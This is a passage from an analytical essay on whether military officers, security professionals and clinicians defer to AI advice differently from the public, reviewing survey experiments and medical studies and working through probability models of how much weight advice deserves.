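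The researchers compared people who had attended West Point with people who had not, without training either group, and the groups differed in many other ways. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless presents the result as proof that training works. In the same article, Horowitz says more cautiously that the study suggests such training "could be effective". Kahn and colleagues say that the causal mechanism is beyond the scope of their paper, but their conclusion suggests that education and training can reduce these biases.

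West Point's academic theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine: Leadership on the Emerging Battlefield", according to Defense One. To find out whether teaching cadets about AI affects how often they follow wrong machine advice, the academy could randomly assign some to take an AI course in the autumn and the others in the spring, then test everyone between the two courses. Comparing new entrants with final-year cadets would be easier but less conclusive, because weaker students may have dropped out before their final year. Testing civilian students in the same year would show how much of the difference is specific to the academy.

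Even if a course worked on this task, other kinds of error would remain untested. Respondents always received a recommendation before they could revise an answer, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission, such as failing to act because a warning system gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues also point out that procedures could require personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. An officer with no personal bias towards machines might then follow wrong advice because of orders.

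The result is most useful for predicting how well-educated junior officers would perform a similar task. It may not be typical even within the armed forces. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches and officers later in their careers, who might be more or less prone to automation bias.

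Whether this result extends to senior elites depends on why the cadets made fewer errors. If it was because they were skilled at recognising aircraft, a general or head of government who cannot interpret warning data might be misled as easily as the citizens were, despite decades of experience. If it was because military education had taught them to check advice, senior officers might share that habit, but many civilian leaders would not.

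## How do serving officers and security professionals respond to AI in a crisis?

West Point cadets are years away from advising a president, but other studies have tested more senior people, including majors and colonels at the American war colleges, national security experts and emergency managers. None of these studies had a matching public sample. Each can show how its own respondents reacted to a treatment, but estimating how that effect differs from the effect on the public requires results from a different experiment. The comparison is more reliable when the two experiments match closely.

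### Intelligence that a machine has analysed

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, ran two survey experiments on US national security experts. In one, which presented a crisis between states, the experts were less likely to take military action when AI rather than humans had analysed the intelligence. The Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, a summary of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, calls AI's effect on the experts' decisions significant. Neither that summary nor the article's abstract gives the size of the effect.

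This is compatible with Tao's experiment, in which a warning from a reliable AI made volunteers more likely to launch, because Tao compared an AI warning with no warning, while Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg compared AI with humans. In a hypothetical case, 10% of experts would attack with no new intelligence, 30% after an AI report of hostile preparations and 45% after the same report from human analysts. The AI report would add 20 percentage points, but experts would still act on it less often than on the human report.

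Their reluctance has two possible explanations. They may give a machine's report less weight than a human's, or they may become wary of using force whenever a machine is involved. A simple model shows how to tell these apart. It treats an expert's final estimate of the danger as a weighted average, where *w* is the weight that the expert gives to the report:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × reported estimate

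Suppose an expert's own estimate of the danger is 30%, and the expert gives a human report a weight of 0.6 and an AI report a weight of 0.4. If the report puts the danger at 80%, the expert's estimate rises to 60% with the human report and 50% with the AI one. If the report puts it at 10%, the estimate falls to 18% with the human report and 22% with the AI one. Someone who discounts AI would therefore be less inclined to attack after an alarming AI report, but slightly more inclined to attack after a reassuring one. A general wariness would reduce attacks in both cases.

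If experts discount AI advice, then during a false alarm an AI system's correct report that no attack is under way will calm them less than the same report from a human analyst would. To test this, an experiment would have to vary both the source of the report and its content.

The closest evidence from citizens comes from the aircraft task, where young respondents, unlike the experts, treated AI and human advisers almost alike. But identifying an aircraft is a much smaller decision than attacking another country. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were particularly averse to AI when a strike would cause high collateral damage, so the difference could be due to the stakes as easily as to expertise. Researchers could settle this by giving citizens the same crisis the experts faced, since ordinary respondents can follow a short scenario about a dispute between states.

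### An accident with a rival's AI weapon

In the other experiment's scenario, a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more warranted when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude that practitioners are less forgiving of AI systems than of people who make similar mistakes.

The experts may instead have been angry with the rival government. Its leaders can blame a human operator's misfire on one person who disobeyed orders or panicked, but they are responsible for choosing to field an AI weapon, and retaliation might discourage them from doing so again. If this explains the result, experts should be more lenient when they learn that the rival had tested the weapon thoroughly. Testing should matter less if the experts simply hold machines to a higher standard.

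AI made the experts less willing to use force in one experiment and more willing in the other, so the results don't show that it makes security professionals cautious in general. The accident experiment also gave the experts no advice to defer to. The same is true of the British study of automated nuclear threats, where members of parliament became somewhat more willing to back down. But the parliamentarians could still hope to avert the threatened attack by giving way, whereas the experts were judging an accident that had already happened.

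*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites work by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka in which misidentifying targets reduced Americans' support for fully autonomous weapons more than any other factor. That suggests the public would react in the same direction as the experts. But approving of a type of weapon is different from deciding whether to retaliate against a country that used one, so the size of any gap between the public and the experts remains unknown.

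### Which military AI do senior officers trust?

In October 2023, Lushenko ran a survey experiment with senior officers at the US Army War College and the US Naval War College, the kind of officers from whom the armed forces choose their future generals and admirals. Most respondents were between 36 and 55. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier commentary on the same survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses and describes them as a convenience sample, meaning people the researcher could reach, who may not represent the armed forces.

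The officers imagined a large war in which US Army forces used a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary, meaning a state of similar military strength. In a conjoint experiment, each officer then rated nine versions of this technology. Lushenko randomly varied nine features:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose (strikes, or non-lethal tasks such as protection, relaying communications or collecting intelligence)
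- the precision (moderate, substantial or maximum)
- the degree of autonomy (manual, full, or a mix of human and machine control)
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of friendly soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission (low, medium or high)
- the regulation (none, American or international)
- the other country using the technology (China, Russia, France, Turkey, Israel or Saudi Arabia)

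Officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Under the usual conversion, (rating − 1) / 4, a score of 0.5 is neutral and 0.70 corresponds to 3.8 out of 5.

The features varied independently, so Lushenko could average the ratings at each level of precision and expect the other features to balance out. Average trust was 0.70 at maximum precision, 0.62 at substantial and 0.59 at moderate. The 95% intervals extend about 0.03 either way, so the officers clearly trusted the most precise technology more, but the difference between the other two could be chance. One officer wanted any strike system without a human to hold accountable to be more than 95% accurate.

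Lushenko's main regression gives the effect of changing one feature at a time:

| Change in the technology | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | Equivalent on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes → intelligence collection | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| Moderate → maximum precision | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Mixed control → full autonomy | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Fewest → most civilian deaths | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Medium → high contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.20 |
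| No regulation → international regulation | +0.09 | +0.36 |

The officers trusted technologies under mixed control (0.68) more than either fully autonomous ones (0.59) or manually operated ones. If they simply disliked machines, they would have trusted manual operation most. They particularly distrusted full autonomy in strikes, which lowered trust by 0.12. Neither the platform nor the other country using the technology made a meaningful difference.

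In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko wrote that service members question the merits of working with AI-enabled machines, but the officers' trust ratings were higher than that suggests. Their average trust was about 0.65, somewhat above neutral, whichever platform or foreign user they read about. The lowest average Lushenko reports, for technologies that killed the most civilians, was 0.47, just below neutral. The officers seem to have been fairly trusting but selective. They were also consistent, giving the same answer 87% of the time when a scenario came up twice.

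### Regulation, and what Americans said a year earlier

Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) ran the closest public counterpart, *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, with 1,008 American adults in October 2022. Each respondent rated four AI technologies for trust and support. The researchers varied where people would use the technology (in cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance or social media moderation), how precise and autonomous it was, and who regulated it. At the three levels of precision, the technology was correct 85%, 90% or 99% of the time. Lushenko based the levels of precision and autonomy in the officers' experiment on those in this study.

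According to Lushenko, Kreps and colleagues found that citizens, like the officers, preferred more accurate AI with less machine control. Citizens did not respond to who regulated the technology, whereas international regulation raised the officers' trust by 0.09.

The two surveys asked about different kinds of regulation, so that contrast may not reflect a difference in effects. The citizens rated technologies regulated by government agencies, private industry, or individual or community users. They did not rate an unregulated technology, which was the baseline for the officers, or an internationally regulated one.

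Both groups may care whether an AI is regulated but not much about who regulates it. The officers' average trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation, a difference that was not significant. Lushenko had predicted that international regulation would earn the most trust, but the data show only that the officers preferred some regulation to none.

A small sample is unlikely to explain the citizens' indifference. The citizens gave about 4,000 ratings, or some 1,340 for each type of regulator. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, the margin of error on a difference between two regulators would be a little over 0.02, or somewhat more because each person gave several ratings. An effect as large as the officers' 0.09 would almost certainly have been detectable.

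Researchers could get a better comparison from the existing data. About 800 of the citizens' ratings, roughly a fifth, concern armed drones and use the same levels of precision and autonomy as the officers' ratings. Researchers could use these to calculate how much maximum precision raises citizens' trust in armed drones, then subtract that from the officers' effect of 0.11.

Even this comparison would be imprecise. With about 800 ratings from each group and the same assumed spread, the estimated gap between the groups would have a margin of error of about 0.07, and the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.10. Researchers would probably notice if citizens ignored precision or cared about it twice as much as the officers did, but they could easily miss anything in between.

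### Why a trust rating is not deference

Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about trust in AI for "strategic-level decision-making", such as whether to use force. But the officers read about a technology that Army forces were using in a war and that might carry out strikes or relay messages. They did not receive a recommendation from a machine. *Trust but verify* described the same survey as a study of partnering with machines on the battlefield.

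The survey did not test whether the officers' attitudes apply at every level of war. Lushenko argues that they probably do, because such officers are responsible for turning tactical operations into strategic results. This is plausible for a feature like precision, which anyone would want in both a drone and an adviser. Lushenko suggests that researchers who disagree could add scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

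The officers also knew how the technology had performed, including how many civilians it had killed. Someone who receives an AI warning of an attack has to decide before knowing the result, so the largest effect in the survey depends on information that no adviser or commander would have in time. That effect may not reflect confidence in the technology either, because an officer could believe that a weapon works exactly as designed and still give it a low rating because it kills a thousand civilians.

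To observe deference, a researcher needs to know what people thought before and after the advice. A general trust rating cannot replace these measurements. Two officers might both rate their trust in a warning system 3 out of 5, but one has time to check the radar and rejects its warning, while the other has two minutes and accepts it.

People also use and support technologies that they do not trust. Kreps and colleagues found that citizens' support for AI exceeded their trust in it, and that the gap was largest for police surveillance. In Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's US Army War College podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko said that senior officers also support "capabilities they don't trust" because military leaders present the technology as game-changing. If that is right, an officer who doubts an AI system might follow its advice anyway.

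Lushenko says the results contradict scholars who think that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results show that officers can tell a precise technology from an imprecise one when a survey describes the difference. But people who ask for high precision in a questionnaire may still accept a wrong answer from a machine they are using. The West Point cadets were sceptical that AI is more accurate than humans, yet wrong advice still misled some of them. Researchers would have to give senior officers the aircraft task or a crisis like Tao's to learn whether they respond differently.

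### Younger and foreign officers

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at US universities. According to *Trust but verify*, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate technologies, particularly those that contributed most to the mission.

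The two surveys serve as a paired experiment within the armed forces, and they found that cadets and senior officers differed in how much they trusted AI. If the cadets' trust also depended less on precision, the groups differed in the size of that effect too. Either way, results from cadets may not apply to the people who command them. The surveys cannot show whether cadets will become more demanding as their careers advance, because senior officers are older as well as more experienced.

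*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) questions the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. On a podcast, Lushenko said their research suggested that cadets could learn to trust "minotaur" warfare, in which humans fight under an AI's command. Sparrow warned senior commanders and scholars against assuming that younger people share their attitudes. Predicting generals' attitudes from those of cadets calls for the same caution.

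Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025) studied senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. Lushenko reports that these officers considered largely the same factors as the Americans when judging AI in tactical, operational and strategic decisions. This makes it less likely that the American results are peculiar to US forces, but the British study adds no comparison with civilians.

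### When AI has authority over the crisis

Christopher Whyte studied behaviour during a crisis more directly, running two large simulations with military and policy professionals for his article *Bolts from the blue*. Participants faced a crisis with no AI, with AI as a decision-support tool, or with AI that had the authority to make decisions by itself. According to a summary by the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge. With AI as a tactical aid, they behaved much more as people do in an ordinary crisis.

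Whyte saw little disruption when AI served as a tool rather than making the decision itself, which is the relevant result for a president or officer who receives advice. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, however, found that experts changed their decisions even when AI only analysed the intelligence. The results may differ because AI replaced the human analysts in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiment, whereas a support tool may leave analysts in place for decision-makers to rely on.

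Two earlier experiments on AI in cyber conflict, reported in Whyte's *Learning to trust Skynet* (2023), give a reason to worry about that reliance. Decision-makers were willing to act on less information when they believed that a human was involved alongside the AI. This belief also weakened the benefit of technical expertise, which otherwise helped people judge whether an input was credible. Participants who behave normally with an AI aid may therefore have judged it correctly or assumed that somebody else had checked its output. The American promise to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions could encourage the same assumption.

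Hesitation is also hard to interpret. Whyte attributes it to uncertainty about what the AI can do, who is in command and who bears moral responsibility. A person who asks for more intelligence has neither accepted nor rejected the AI's advice. The request is sensible if there is time to answer it, but a president with only minutes to decide might get no answer, and the hesitation would then use up time without improving the decision.

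None of the experiments on citizens measured requests for information. Tao's volunteers saw a fixed set of 25 indicators, and the aircraft spotters saw a single picture. A version of Whyte's simulations for the public would need to let people request more information, preferably with each request taking up time. If citizens also asked for more when AI was in charge, the hesitation would probably come from the novelty of the situation rather than from professional training.

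### When the attacker has the AI

Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem*, reports a similar hesitation among homeland security and emergency professionals. Almost 700 people from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia took part, according to the VCU Wilder School. In the scenario, a foreign government was interfering in an election in their country. Some participants faced human hackers, others faced hackers with some help from AI, and the rest learned that a "strategic" AI program was running the whole attack.

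Participants who faced the strategic AI doubted their training, held back and asked for more intelligence, while the other two groups generally followed theirs. The AI belonged to the attacker, so the hesitation is a reaction to an unfamiliar opponent and cannot show how far professionals would defer to an AI adviser.

The small group of participants who believed that AI could fully replace their profession reacted differently. They took risks and pressed ahead against the strategic AI. The university's account calls this reckless, but Whyte's abstract claims only that AI's restraining effect disappeared among these people and that education did less to steer them towards prudent choices. The absence of that restraint does not necessarily make them reckless, since they may have acted just as they would have against human hackers.

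The sample size also limits the precision of the results. If the almost 700 participants were split evenly across the three versions, each version had about 230 people. For a choice that about half of them make, the difference between two versions would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If one in ten held the replacement view, each version would have only about 23 such people, and the margin for them would be about 29 points. Whyte also could not randomly assign beliefs about AI, and people who expect a machine to take over their work may already have been less attached to their training.

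Citizens could easily play the same election scenario, and many have opinions about whether AI will replace their jobs. But a public sample could not show whether AI makes people abandon professional training, because most citizens have no such training.

Officials would also discuss an AI's output with colleagues before acting on it. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) expect AI to influence groupthink as well as the speed of decisions. A survey of individuals cannot measure the effect on groupthink, but wargames could. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used a series of experimental wargames whose players had at least ten years of national security experience. Running the same games with teams of citizens would allow a direct comparison between groups of professionals and groups from the public.

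### Who should decide on nuclear use?

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. The institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that they included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. The sample is closer to the people who advise a president than any group of cadets is.

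Almost all of them (96%) said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% agreed that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications. They agreed less on limits beyond nuclear weapons, with 70% supporting a ban on autonomous military action and 56% a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation.

These answers show the limits respondents want on what AI does, but they give little evidence of how readily respondents would defer to its advice. A person who insists that a human must decide can still follow the machine's recommendation when making the decision. The same respondents saw decision support as one of AI's largest military opportunities, but ranked AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command as the top military risk. They leaned against integrating AI into nuclear command and control, and the outcome they feared most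 was an accident.

The survey had no experimental treatment, so it can't show what would change these opinions. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they were unusually knowledgeable about the subject. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project, and people who share its concerns may have been more willing to take part.

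A Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults from April and May 2025 allows a loose comparison with the public. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 41% believed AI tools would help detect military threats and 38% believed they would improve intelligence. Gallup asked what AI would achieve, while the institute asked what AI should be allowed to do, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

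Citizens may respond differently from the war college officers to a rival's use of AI, but the poll measured support, while the officers were asked about trust. Citizens became more favourable to AI weapons when they considered a rival building them, and strong support rose by 13 percentage points. The officers' trust was about the same whether China, Russia or an American ally also used the technology. A citizen can want the United States to match China's AI weapons without thinking that such weapons work any better, so a public survey would have to ask about trust to establish a difference.

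The table sets out the closest public evidence for each study.

| Study and sample | Outcome | Direction | Comparison with the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg: US national security experts | Military action after AI or human analysis of intelligence | Less action with AI | Citizens treated AI and human advisers almost alike, but in an aircraft task |
| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg: US national security experts | Retaliation for a rival's fatal accident | More retaliation if the weapon used AI | Errors also lower citizens' support for autonomous weapons; nothing on retaliation |
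| Lushenko: nearly 100 US war college officers | Trust in a described technology | Higher with precision, some human control and regulation | Same direction for precision and control; regulation questions do not match |
| Whyte, *Bolts from the blue*: military and policy professionals | Hesitation and requests for intelligence | More of both when AI has authority | None |
| Whyte: almost 700 security and emergency professionals | Response to an attack on an election | More hesitation if AI runs the attack, except among those who expect AI to replace them | None |
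| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues: 111 practitioners and experts | Opinions on limits for AI | 96% want a human to decide on nuclear use | Gallup asked Americans different questions about military AI |

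## Does expertise weaken or strengthen deference to a machine?

Officers and officials differ from most citizens in what they know about the task, what they know about AI and how senior they are. These traits can have opposite effects on deference. Domain expertise gives a person grounds to reject a wrong warning. People who know about AI may understand where such systems fail, or may merely be more comfortable with them. Seniority, meaning rank and years of service, brings confidence and responsibility but not necessarily either kind of knowledge.

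The British Post Office scandal shows that seniority can do little to prevent deference to a machine. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues describe the case as automation bias, although the system did not use AI. Its users accepted the figures even though this implied that hundreds of branch managers were thieves. Years of running a large organisation evidently did not equip the Post Office's leaders to question the software.

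### How much should an expert defer?

Someone who defers less than other people may simply need advice less. As in the comparison of cadets and citizens, let the person be right with probability *p* and the machine with probability *q*, with independent errors. If real and false warnings are equally likely beforehand, the chance that the machine is right when the two disagree is

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

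Let the machine be right 75% of the time, the novice 60% and the expert 80%:

novice: (0.75 × 0.40) / (0.75 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

expert: (0.75 × 0.20) / (0.75 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 0.43

If a machine is right 75% of the time, a novice who is right 60% of the time should switch to its answer, and an expert who is right 80% of the time should not. Both would be doing as well as they can, but a researcher who only counted switches might conclude that the expert is averse to algorithms.

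An officer who is right 60% of the time but believes the figure is 80% will never switch either, and will stay at 60% when following the advice would have raised it to 75%. This officer's choices look just like the real expert's, so to tell them apart a researcher has to measure how often each is right without advice. The cadets who followed wrong advice less often than civilians may have shown sound judgment, overconfidence or some of both.

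Experts also know some cases better than others. Suppose the expert's 80% is an average of 95% on clear readings and 65% on ambiguous ones, in equal numbers. The expert should then overrule the machine on the clear readings and follow it on the ambiguous ones, which would raise overall accuracy to 85%, 5 points higher than never deferring. Under this benchmark, experts should still listen to the machine when they have reason to doubt themselves.

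In nuclear warning, the two answers are far from equally likely. An attack on an ordinary night is extremely improbable, and that should count against any alarm. If the machine is equally accurate whether or not there is an attack, its warning multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the novice's contrary reading divides them by 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. Even odds become 2 to 1, the same 0.67 as before, but odds of 1 to 999 become 2 to 999, or about 0.2%. That might justify waking a superior, but even the novice should think the warning is false.

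### When person and machine share the same faulty data

The officer's and the AI's errors are often related, because both may be looking at the same satellite feed. Suppose the feed misleads both of them in 15% of cases and their errors are otherwise unrelated. The officer is still right 80% of the time overall, and the AI 75%.

| Expert 80% right, machine 75% right | Independent errors | Shared feed misleads both in 15% of cases |
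|---|---|---|
| How often they agree | 65% | 86% |
| Chance that they are right when they agree | 92% | 82% |
| Chance that the machine is right when they disagree | 43% | 32% |

When an expert and a machine disagree, the more accurate of the two is the better one to believe, whether or not they share data. The share of cases in which only the machine is right, minus the share in which only the expert is right, always equals the machine's accuracy minus the expert's (*q* − *p*), however their errors are related. Sharing data does make agreement less informative. With independent errors, the machine's support raises the expert's confidence from 80% to 92%. With a shared feed it adds only 2 points, and an expert who overlooks this will be far too confident.

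Professionals seem to overlook that AI advice can overlap with what they already know. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave AI predictions to professional radiologists, who treated the predictions as statistically independent of their own information. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did.

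Petrov faced the same problem, since sunlight could cause all the satellites to give a false alarm at once. An AI aid that used only data from those satellites could have repeated the error, and a second machine using the same sensors would have added little. A physically different source, such as radar, is a more useful check.

### Security professionals who discounted advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, provide the best direct evidence that security professionals defer less than the public. Unlike the studies of war college officers and of professionals in simulated crises, theirs was a paired experiment. Seventy US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, did the same four tasks as 301 online workers. They guessed a person's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for three events:

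- Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016.
- A North American country, the EU or one of its members would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016.
- Britain would formally begin the process of leaving the EU before July 2017.

Everyone then saw the same advice and could revise their answers. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it came from people. Logg and colleagues measured deference by how much weight people gave the advice, as in the model of how experts weigh an intelligence report. For example, a person who starts at 30%, reads advice of 54% and moves to 36% has moved 6 of the 24 points towards the advice, which is a weight of 25%.

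The professionals gave advice much less weight than the online workers did (p < 0.001), and less than the roughly 30% that is common in research on advice. The two groups also differed in how they responded to the source of the advice (p = 0.025). The online workers gave more weight to the algorithm than to people, while the professionals heavily discounted both. The professionals therefore resisted advice in general, unlike the experts in the crisis between states, who acted more cautiously on intelligence analysed by AI than on intelligence analysed by people.

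A low weight is not a mistake in itself. When neither estimate is biased and their errors are independent, the weight that makes the combined estimate most accurate is

best weight on advice = person's error variance / (person's error variance + adviser's error variance)

If a forecaster is typically off by 10 points and an adviser by 20, the best weight on the advice is 100 / (100 + 400), or 20%. If the forecaster is typically off by 30 points, it is 900 / (900 + 400), or 69%. Professionals who really did know more should therefore have moved less toward the advice.

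Logg and colleagues argue that these professionals adjusted their forecasts too little in response to the advice, because their accuracy suffered. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was labelled as coming from people, but the online workers did better than the professionals when it was labelled as coming from the algorithm (p = 0.042 for the difference between the groups in the label's effect).

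That result rests on three forecasts, and the advice on them was poor. The advice put Tesla's chance of hitting its target at 20%, and Tesla missed by fewer than 4,000 cars. It put the chance of sanctions by the deadline at only 12%, and they came three days before it. It put the chance that Britain would begin to leave at 54%, and Britain did. Logg and colleagues scored accuracy with the Brier score, a measure of error that runs from 0 to 2. Anyone who adopted the advice would have averaged 0.68, worse than the 0.50 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

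On the sanctions question, moving towards the advice made a forecast worse unless the person had started below 12%. If the event in that question had happened a few days later, or Tesla had sold a few thousand more cars, the comparison of accuracy might have been quite different. The experiment is good evidence that security professionals take less advice than the public, but weak evidence that they are wrong to do so.

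The professionals were also experts only in a rather loose sense. On a scale from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 ("multiple times a day"), they averaged 3.7 for how often they made forecasts at work, compared with 2.3 for the online workers. The professionals were older, and 67 of the 70 were men. Perhaps people in authority get used to giving advice rather than taking it, which would be an effect of seniority, not skill.

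### Doubting the machine or overrating oneself

People can give a machine's advice too little weight because they underrate the machine or overrate their own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky separated these causes in a fact-checking experiment (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025). Their participants were ordinary American adults, so the study cannot show whether experts are overconfident, but the same method could be used to test them.

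In its first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false. They could look things up, and they saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They got 73.5% right, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI (73.3%). They did worse than the AI when its estimates were confident and better when its estimates were uncertain.

In a second stage, Agarwal and colleagues had the same people judge some statements with the AI's estimate and some without it, to work out how they combined the estimate with their own information. Using both perfectly would have raised accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have gained 1.7 of those points, and correcting their distrust of the AI only 0.1.

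The earlier experiment on radiologists gave the opposite diagnosis. A common model of both groups is

log odds of final estimate = *b* × log odds of AI's estimate + *c* × log odds of own estimate

If the two sources are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the right weights are *b* = 1 and *c* = 1. Agarwal and colleagues report *b* = 0.26 and *c* = 0.87 for the radiologists, and *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 1.6 for the public.

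Suppose a person with no view of their own (50%) learns that the AI puts the chance of something at 80%. The right response is 80%. By these weights, a member of the public would say 75% and a radiologist only 59%. If the person's own information points to 20%, the two sources are equally strong and should cancel out at 50%, but the radiologist would say 30% and the member of the public 25%. Both respond too little to the AI, for different reasons.

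The researchers suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it. Because the two groups did different tasks with different AI systems, this is a hypothesis about a gap in effects that has not been measured. It still matters for training, because seeing the machine's record would help an officer who distrusts it, but an overconfident officer needs to see their own record.

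### Experience and wrong advice in medicine

Medicine has far more evidence than defence on how experts treat AI advice, and much of it concerns wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists with differing experience to assess 50 mammograms on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram, and its suggestions were right for the first ten but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

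| Experience of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience weakened the effect, but much of it remained. Each difference combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, so it overstates the harm. The size of the gap between experience levels is also uncertain, because the 27 participants were divided among three levels.

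Some of this deference was reasonable, given what the radiologists had seen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that the ten correct suggestions served to make the system credible. A simple rule for estimating reliability from a short record is (successes + 1) / (trials + 2), which gives 11/12, or about 92%. In a task with two possible answers, an expert who is 80% accurate should switch when a machine that is 92% accurate disagrees. The system was right in only 70% of the later cases, but its users could learn that only by using it.

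Other studies also suggest that expertise weakens deference. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced the accuracy of radiography students by 9.6% and that of qualified radiographers by 4.3%. The qualified radiographers also trusted the AI less than the students did.

Expertise can reduce deference to wrong advice without reducing the use of right advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* measured both in the diagnosis of ear infections. Its index of automation bias, where a value above 1 means that the AI tends to mislead, was 1.4 among medical students and 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years' experience. Its index of harmful aversion, meaning that participants held on to wrong diagnoses, was 1.1 among the students and 0.68 among the experienced doctors.

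*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found the opposite. Specialists were more likely than non-specialists to change a right diagnosis to a wrong one when the AI had supported the right one, and less likely to correct a mistake when the AI was right (p = 0.042 for each). Confidence in their first answers cannot explain why specialists dropped right answers that the AI had supported, so the result may reflect difficult images more than resistance to AI.

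*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Ten of them tested whether expertise affected how often clinicians followed the AI. Experts followed it less often than non-experts in five of these studies, and there was no clear relationship in the other five. This count ignores the size and quality of the studies, but it gives little support to the idea that domain expertise strengthens deference.

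Whether the lower deference is good depends on how accurate the machine is. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how experienced tutors and online novices judged teaching decisions with AI advice. The novices trusted the AI more, so they made more mistakes when it was wrong, but they were still more accurate overall because it was usually right. Similarly, a sceptical officer would do worse than a trusting one with a very accurate warning aid, but better with a poor one.

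### Years in the job and years with the machine

None of these experiments lasted long enough for users to get used to a system. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system before and after the hospitals introduced a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 real scans, so errors could be fatal.

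Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings in their first year with it and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right or stopped checking it carefully, but the data don't show which. Hospitals may also have encouraged them to agree with it to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

Years since medical school had no clear effect on deference. Agreement with the tool's positive findings fell by an estimated 0.18 percentage points per year of experience (p = 0.242). Over 20 years that is a fall of less than 4 points, with a 95% interval from roughly a 10-point fall to a 2-point rise. Deference therefore changed much more with time using the tool than with time in the profession. Individual radiologists also differed widely. Even after five years, some rejected half of the positive findings and others rejected almost none.

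The radiologists accepted 97% of the tool's all-clears but only 84% of its positive findings. Under the benchmark, they should accept all-clears more often when a condition is rare, so the gap need not reflect a bias against bad news. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite pooled research in which such tools detect 88% of clots and clear 86% of healthy scans. If 10% of patients have a clot, about 41% of such a tool's positive findings and 98% of its all-clears would be correct. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a missile warning, because real attacks are rarer.

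### Does AI knowledge protect experts?

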